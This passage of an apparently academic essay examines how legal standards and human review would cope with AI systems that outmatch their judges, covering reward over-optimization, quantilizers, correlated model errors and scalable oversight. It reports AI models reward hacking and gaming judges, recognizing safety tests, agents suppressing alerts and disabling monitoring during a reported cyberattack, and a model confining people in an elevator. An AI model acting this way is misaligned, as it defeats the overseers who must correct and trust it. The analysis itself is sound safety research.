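where *α* reflects how fast selection helps at first and *β* how fast errors build up. The gain peaks at a distance of *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. For instance, if it peaked at *d* = 2, the best number of answers to compare would be about 150, and the whole gain would disappear at about 24 million. Random error of the regressional kind would only have slowed the rise, so something worse must have caused the fall. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

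Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much search a given amount of data can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. Their theory also implies that doubling the comparisons supports a search through about twice as many answers, and that searching much further risks over-optimization.

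Other recent work finds the same rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. Selection raises the average true value from 0.31 to about 0.68, but stronger selection concentrates on an overrated output worth only 0.10. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robot-control models that chose among more candidate actions increasingly picked ones with overoptimistic scores.

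In a legal example, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%. The model had mostly stopped giving usable answers because its responses grew until the length limit cut them off before the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. An automatic check of the citations did not help, because every case name it extracted looked plausible.

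In most of these experiments, the researchers could see the fall because they could compare the reward with a true score, which nobody has for "reasonable care".

### Tax avoidance and undiscovered gaps

People with enough money at stake have long searched the law for gaps. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, received its stock in a "reorganization", and dissolved it within days. Each step matched the wording of the tax statute, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the statute was meant for reorganizations of real businesses. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge and tugboat cases, had reached the same result in the lower court, though he accepted that people may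 arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low.

Legislatures have since written similar standards into statutes. Under American law, a transaction can now be disregarded if it does not meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, or if it has no substantial purpose besides tax. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 covers tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The repetition is deliberate. A scheme escapes the rule if someone could reasonably consider it reasonable, even if many people disagree.

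When people began optimizing against detailed tax rules, lawmakers responded with open-textured standards. Kaplow's point about timing helps explain why. An adviser can search a written rule for gaps before setting up a scheme, but under a standard has to guess how a judge will later treat the scheme.

This gives the precedent argument some support, because it shows that vague standards can work against people trying to get around them. But they work partly because human search is slow and expensive. Nobody will spend $50,000 in legal fees to devise a scheme that saves $5,000, but the search would be worthwhile if an AI system could do it for $50. If the system could also predict judges' decisions accurately, it could look for schemes that a court would wrongly approve, exploiting gaps in the judge's understanding instead of gaps in the wording.

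Some gaps take effect without any judge approving them. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) borrows a term from computer security for unnoticed flaws in the law that cause serious disruption as soon as someone discovers them and take weeks or months to repair. For example, Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 it emerged that several members were dual citizens, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

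To test whether AI could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant them in real statutes, for instance by slightly narrowing a definition so that conduct everyone assumed was illegal became lawful. The best of six models found 10% of the flaws, and the others found between 2% and 7%. These scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do, because the models date from the first half of 2025. The test was also harder than real life in one respect, since each puzzle had a single correct answer, whereas someone searching a whole legal system needs to find only one of its flaws. Lawmakers could use the same ability to find and repair flaws before others exploit them.

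### Would understanding the purpose be enough?

One reply is that a capable model will understand what a standard is for and will not be misled by its wording. Kolt and colleagues include purposive interpretation, which reads a rule in light of its aims, among the methods designers could adapt for AI. They think current systems cannot do the moral reasoning this requires, but later ones may. A system that interpreted the law's special treatment of reorganizations in light of its purpose would have rejected Mrs. Gregory's scheme.

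But a system can understand a purpose without pursuing it. Good tax advisers know what a statute is meant to achieve, which helps them predict which schemes a court will strike down. If an AI system's score depends on a judge's approval, understanding the standard better also makes it easier to find cases that the judge gets wrong. Sahoo and Shenk's model offers a small hint that a model's behavior may not reflect its ability. After training, it was right 66% of the time when it answered, up from 56% before, though it gave only about 35 answers.

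Even a system that sincerely tried to follow a standard's purpose would sometimes misread it. The purpose itself may also be unsettled in a case that nobody considered, as in Hart's example of the toy car.

A stronger reply is that an AI system might treat the law as a guide rather than an obstacle. Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law like a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Hart objected that this leaves out the many people who use legal rules to decide how they ought to behave. Boeglin's idea of law as a coach relies on the attitude Hart described. The duties Boeglin would carry over to AI include good faith and fair dealing, which can stop one party to a contract from exploiting its wording against the other.

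A system with this attitude would not look for the judge's mistakes, which would remove the worst of the problem. But it could still accidentally choose a plan that it had wrongly judged lawful. Suppose it generates 1,000 plans, discards every one it believes to be unlawful, and takes the most profitable of the rest. If unlawful plans tend to be more profitable, the plan it takes may well be an unlawful one that it failed to catch. An honest businessperson runs a smaller risk of this because they usually consider only three or four plans.

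Developers would also have to train an AI system to accept the law as people do, and training is itself a search for behavior that scores well. Wang and colleagues' model ended up praising itself without needing a prior wish to cheat. Anyone who hopes for this acceptance therefore has to explain why training would produce it and not just behavior that the judge approves.

### Limiting the search

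The remaining reply is to search less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor for a system called a quantilizer, which works like this:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example by weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by their score.
3. Choose at random from the top tenth, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

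The top tenth contains 10% of the original probability, so restricting the choice to it makes each action there ten times as likely as before. No action can become more than ten times as likely. If *H* is the expected harm from an ordinary action and *q* is the fraction the system chooses from, the expected harm is therefore at most

*H* / *q*.

Suppose that one ordinary plan in 10,000 leads to a disaster that the judge would miss, and that this plan has the highest score. A full optimizer would choose it every time. A system choosing at random from the top tenth of plans would choose it at most once in 1,000 decisions, and one choosing from the top hundredth at most once in 100. The risk falls without anyone having to know which plan is bad. *Embedded Agency* compares this random choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

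The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary actions, which may be careless, as an industry's custom can be in negligence law. Ten times a large risk can be intolerable. The bound also applies only to a single decision. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent decisions is 63%. The system can also choose only things that ordinary people might do. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the system would have to choose from about the top millionth to have a good chance of finding it, and the bound would then allow a millionfold increase in harm.

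Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that the bound also depends on counting harms separately from benefits. Suppose nine out of ten ordinary plans each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the tenth, which scores best, has a hidden harm of 9. The hidden effects average zero, so the ordinary plans look safe, but a system choosing from the top tenth causes a harm of 9 every time. Developers may not be able to count harms separately if they can observe only that ordinary behavior works out well on the whole.

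Carey also tried the method in three simulated games whose scores left out part of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the full optimizers in all three games. They beat imitation of all the demonstrations in one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. In these games, avoiding heavy optimization mattered more than selecting the highest-scoring demonstrations.

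According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens a system's planning everywhere, including where the score is right. More selective limits may weaken it less. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of answers unlike those the reward model usually receives, and its results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. With the robot-control models, choosing less strictly by score helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

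Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when developers can convey very little about what people value, some combination of target and level of optimization does better than uninformed behavior, provided that some of the available uninformed choices are better than others. The theorem does not specify that level. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for finding it when language models choose among several answers, based on the fact that true quality has at most one peak as the search grows. But the method first requires a sample of answers with true scores, and for a standard such as reasonable care, those scores would have to come from the kind of judge whose mistakes caused the problem.

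## Review, scale and reversibility when the decider outmatches its judges

Judges sometimes approve conduct they should have stopped, and the legal system survives this partly because of four conditions. A higher court can understand a decision and reverse it. Different judges and juries make different mistakes. People harmed by a mistake can often get compensation or a new order. Everyone involved has roughly the same abilities and background assumptions, so lawmakers can leave a great deal unsaid. All four conditions weaken if the decider is an AI system far more capable than the people who review it.

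### Reviewers who understand what they review

All three legal standards depend on review. A trial judge can take a negligence case away from a jury, an appeal court can overturn a custody order, and HSE's inspectors can reject an employer's safety case. Reviewers have to understand the decision, and the decider must not control what they see or believe. Reviewers don't have to be better at the job than the decider.

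Appeal courts change few decisions. According to a figure Boeglin cites, they affirm over 90% of American federal trial rulings. Much of the benefit of review probably comes before any appeal, because judges take more care when they expect a competent reader.

Courts already review deciders who know more than they do, such as expert agencies. Kolt and colleagues point out that American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, which partly makes up for the public's inability to supervise experts as they work. In 1983, for example, the US Supreme Court reviewed a road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had decided that the automatic belts would do little good, but had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The justices could see this gap without engineering expertise, and they sent the decision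 back to the agency.

This method would work less well on a superhuman decider. Rival experts in industry and universities read an agency's reasons and tell the court what it would otherwise miss. If no human expert could write a competent reply to an AI system, the court would in effect hear only one side.

The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Kolt and colleagues say that current methods for explaining AI outputs are often unreliable. Jurors have a similar weakness, since participants in Jaeger's experiments misreported what had influenced them. But nobody selects jurors for how well their explanations persuade an appeal court, whereas an AI system trained to win reviewers' approval could learn to give whatever reasons they find convincing. Kolt and colleagues also note that AI models can sometimes recognize a safety test, so good behavior under review may not predict their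 behavior elsewhere.

#### Judging the developer instead

A court that cannot assess an AI system's decision can still assess the company that built it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an intrusion by about 700 AI agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety.

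The defendants are two OpenAI entities. The agents are not legal persons and cannot be sued, so the court has to decide what the company should have done, not what the agents intended or how a reasonable agent would have behaved. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. That is close to what a negligence jury would have to decide, although the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. An earlier suit by Florida, which also targets people and a company rather than a model, does plead negligence over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

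OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost with a similar argument, but working radios were available to them. OpenAI would have a stronger answer if it could show that no lab yet knows how to prevent such attacks, though California could reply that OpenAI should then not have run the tests.

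Judging the developer still takes information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The court has not ruled on any of this. If more capable agents concealed such incidents completely, a state would not know it had a case.

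### Mistakes that do not all happen at once

A negligence verdict binds only the parties, so a jury with a strange idea of reasonable care affects one dispute, and a prejudiced custody judge affects only the families who come before that judge. One AI model could decide cases everywhere at once, so a similar flaw in its judgment could affect all of them.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same new question, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, and each decider has a 1% chance of answering wrongly. In one case, every hospital relies on its own independent expert. In the other, all of them use copies of one AI system that always gives the same answer to the same question.

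| | 1,000 independent deciders | 1,000 copies of one decider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no errors | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 errors | Less than 1% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | Practically zero | 1% |

A health service that could cope with mistakes at ten hospitals might not cope with the same mistake at all of them. The copies' mistake is also harder to notice. When ten hospitals go wrong, their decisions can be compared with those of the other 990, but the copies all give the same answer, so no difference reveals the mistake. A regulator that checked the independent experts on one question would almost certainly find errors. If it checked the copies on 50 questions, it would have about a 60% chance of finding none.

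Real copies usually fall between the two columns, because a flaw affects only the copies that encounter the conditions that trigger it. For example, several Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone.

Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider people who apply to several lenders or employers that all rely on similar models. If three lenders each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one time in 1,000. If they share a model, all three will refuse one time in ten, so applying to the second and third lenders doesn't improve the applicant's chances.

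Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

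The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%.

Some of this agreement is harmless. Twenty competent human recruiters would also reject many of the same people, because some applicants are a poor fit. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the comparison, since models that all fail on hard questions will look alike even if none has influenced the others. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. A surprising event will make almost every forecaster wrong in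 the same direction.

Courts make correlated mistakes too. Knowing the outcome biases every negligence jury the same way, and Holmes's rule for rail crossings lasted seven years before a new case exposed its flaw. An AI system's shared mistake might last longer if nobody outside the system still decided such cases.

Developers can restore some independence. Cohen and colleagues distinguish mistakes that come from random choices during training from mistakes that come from the data. Training again on the same data can help only with the first kind. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject its members, however many models there are. The lenders would need about 4,600 records to reduce that chance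 to 1%. They could instead train each model on separate records, but each model would then learn from fewer records unless the lenders collected more.

A regulator can limit the damage by releasing new versions in stages, though this doesn't make the copies any more independent. If a new version of the hospital system first went to ten of the 1,000 hospitals, a mistake that appeared during the trial period would reach only those ten, but one that took years to appear would still reach them all.

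### Losses that somebody can repair

Negligence law depends on compensation. It lets people act without asking permission and makes them pay if they were careless. Family courts cannot compensate a child for a bad decision, but they can revise a custody order when circumstances change.

Neither remedy is complete. Damages do not bring back a worker who died under an unguarded machine, and a child who returns to a parent at 12 has still lived elsewhere since the age of six. Where courts and lawmakers know they cannot undo a mistake, they often make the decision harder to reach, as with the harm threshold in child protection, the stronger proof needed to end a parent's rights, and the employer's burden of proof in workplace safety.

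These methods suit losses that leave most of society intact. After a pit collapse, other miners and mines remain, and parliament can change the law. A superhuman decider might cause a loss too large for anyone to pay for, or one that removes the people who would have corrected it.

Compensation stops deterring carelessness well before that point. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $100 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be justified under the Hand formula, but a company that considered only its own liability would refuse it.

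California's suit shows the limits of acting after the fact, even on a modest scale. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation proven against each defendant. At that rate, 10,000 violations proven against each of the two defendants would cost $50 million. The court orders the state seeks could matter more, because they would change how OpenAI tests its models. But no order can undo the intruders' access to five customer datasets.

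Some decisions become irreversible gradually. If a city let an AI system plan its water supply for 20 years, its engineers would retire and nobody would train replacements. The council would still have the legal power to switch the system off, but no safe way to use it. The city could guard against this by keeping a trained staff and having them run the network for a few weeks every year. That costs money, and the city would be more tempted to stop with each year that nothing went wrong.

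Lawmakers could also demand more proof for AI decisions that are harder to undo. An AI system might reschedule a pump on its own authority but have to prove its case before closing a reservoir. This works only if the reviewers can evaluate the proof.

### Laws written for people

Under the reasonable person standard, courts judge what a defendant should have foreseen by what someone with ordinary eyesight, memory and time could have foreseen. An AI system that could predict thousands of remote accidents, and prevent each one for a few cents, would have to take precautions against all of them under the Hand formula. If a court instead compared the system with an ordinary person, the system could ignore dangers it had clearly identified. Neither result seems right, and existing cases offer little help in finding a better one.

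Lawmakers also rely on human limits when they decide what to leave legal. One resident's objection to a new building is part of local democracy, but a system that files a million different, well-argued objections overnight could stop a city from building anything, even though each objection is lawful. Kolt and colleagues give the example of financial markets, where large numbers of capable agents could learn to get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating prices.

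Many laws also assume that officials will catch only some offenders. Suppose dropping litter does $5 of harm and wardens catch one offender in 100. With a $500 fine, offenders pay an average of $5 per offense, which equals the harm. If AI cameras caught everyone, the same fine would be 100 times too high. Perfect obedience can be a problem too. Kolt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that won't break the speed limit in a medical emergency, when most people would want it to.

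Judges fill gaps in the law with unwritten assumptions. American courts may set aside a law's literal meaning if it leads to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests adapting this principle for AI. The principle works because judges largely agree on what is absurd. When GPT-4 locked a couple in an elevator to protect them from a virus, it evidently missed something that a human operator would have known without being told. Newer models make fewer such obvious mistakes. The harder cases would be plans so unfamiliar that people have no shared reaction to them.

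Boeglin accepts that some legal concepts may fit AI badly but thinks critics exaggerate the problem. The ban on conflicts of interest exists because human agents are tempted to favor themselves. An AI system might have no such temptation, but its developer would, so the ban is still useful. The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues that a fiduciary relationship assumes two parties who can understand each other's needs, and that speed and scale destroy this. Boeglin replies that an AI system can learn from a fiduciary's duties and try to uphold them even if the law never treats it as a fiduciary. This answers the objection about legal status, but it doesn't help a client who cannot tell whether the system is upholding the duties.

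Kolt and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for another reason. The law has come to govern multinational corporations and large bureaucracies, which, like a superhuman AI system, are more capable than any individual. But because a corporation consists of people, prosecutors can question its staff and send its executives to prison, and its plans advance only as fast as people can hold meetings and write memos. Regulators might have none of these advantages when dealing with a superhuman AI system.

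Legislatures can amend the laws that fit AI systems worst, though usually only after harm has appeared. In the meantime, requiring AI systems to obey laws written for people could slow them down. Kolt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives people time to monitor the systems and step in. A rule that a named person must sign each planning objection would be a nuisance to residents, but a machine could then file only as many objections as people were willing to sign.

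### Bounded authority and AI reviewers

If these conditions weaken as the gap in ability grows, people could limit an AI system's authority to what they can still check and correct. The law of agency offers a model. An employee can act only within the authority the employer has granted, must sometimes ask when instructions are unclear, and cannot freely delegate the job. A chemical company could let an AI system tighten a plant's safety limits on its own but require an engineer's approval to loosen them. The company could also make its authorization of the system expire each year, so that keeping the system would require a decision to renew it.

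The system should have especially little authority over its own limits. Kolt and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems help write the laws that govern AI systems. As one response, they consider restricting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions with people.

Bounds have a drawback, because reviewers also block good decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. Human reviewers stop half of the wrong ones but also 5% of the sound ones. They prevent five mistakes and block about 50 good decisions, so the review is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least roughly ten times as much harm as blocking a good decision. A mistake probably isn't that harmful when the system is choosing a delivery route, but it almost certainly is when the decision could permanently poison a river. Reversibility is therefore a better guide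 than difficulty to where people should keep control.

One reply is that reviewers will have AI too. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This would give a court the skilled opponent it lacks when no human expert can answer the system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also describes supervising each step of a system's reasoning as well as its answer, and protocols meant to work even when the system is trying to defeat them.

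The evidence so far on whether weaker reviewers can judge stronger systems is mixed. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains of review in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. When the final system was 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, review succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 10.0% in a task involving code backdoors and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also reports that weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap is too large. People working with AI sometimes judge better than either does alone, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

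AI reviewers also bring back the problem of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge marked a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another company 67% correct, although the small model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Mistakes also grew more alike as models became more capable, so the strongest reviewer may share the most mistakes with the system it reviews.

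Those models are now old, and a purpose-built reviewer could do better. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor when the two were less alike, which suggests choosing a reviewer that is accurate and makes different mistakes from the system it reviews. A developer could test reviewers by planting known errors in the system's decisions and counting how many they catch, then widen the system's authority only for the kinds of decision where they catch nearly all of them. The limits on the system could then be loosened as well as tightened. But people can plant only errors they can think of, so a perfect score would be little evidence that reviewers can catch errors beyond people's understanding, which are the errors that matter most for irreversible decisions.
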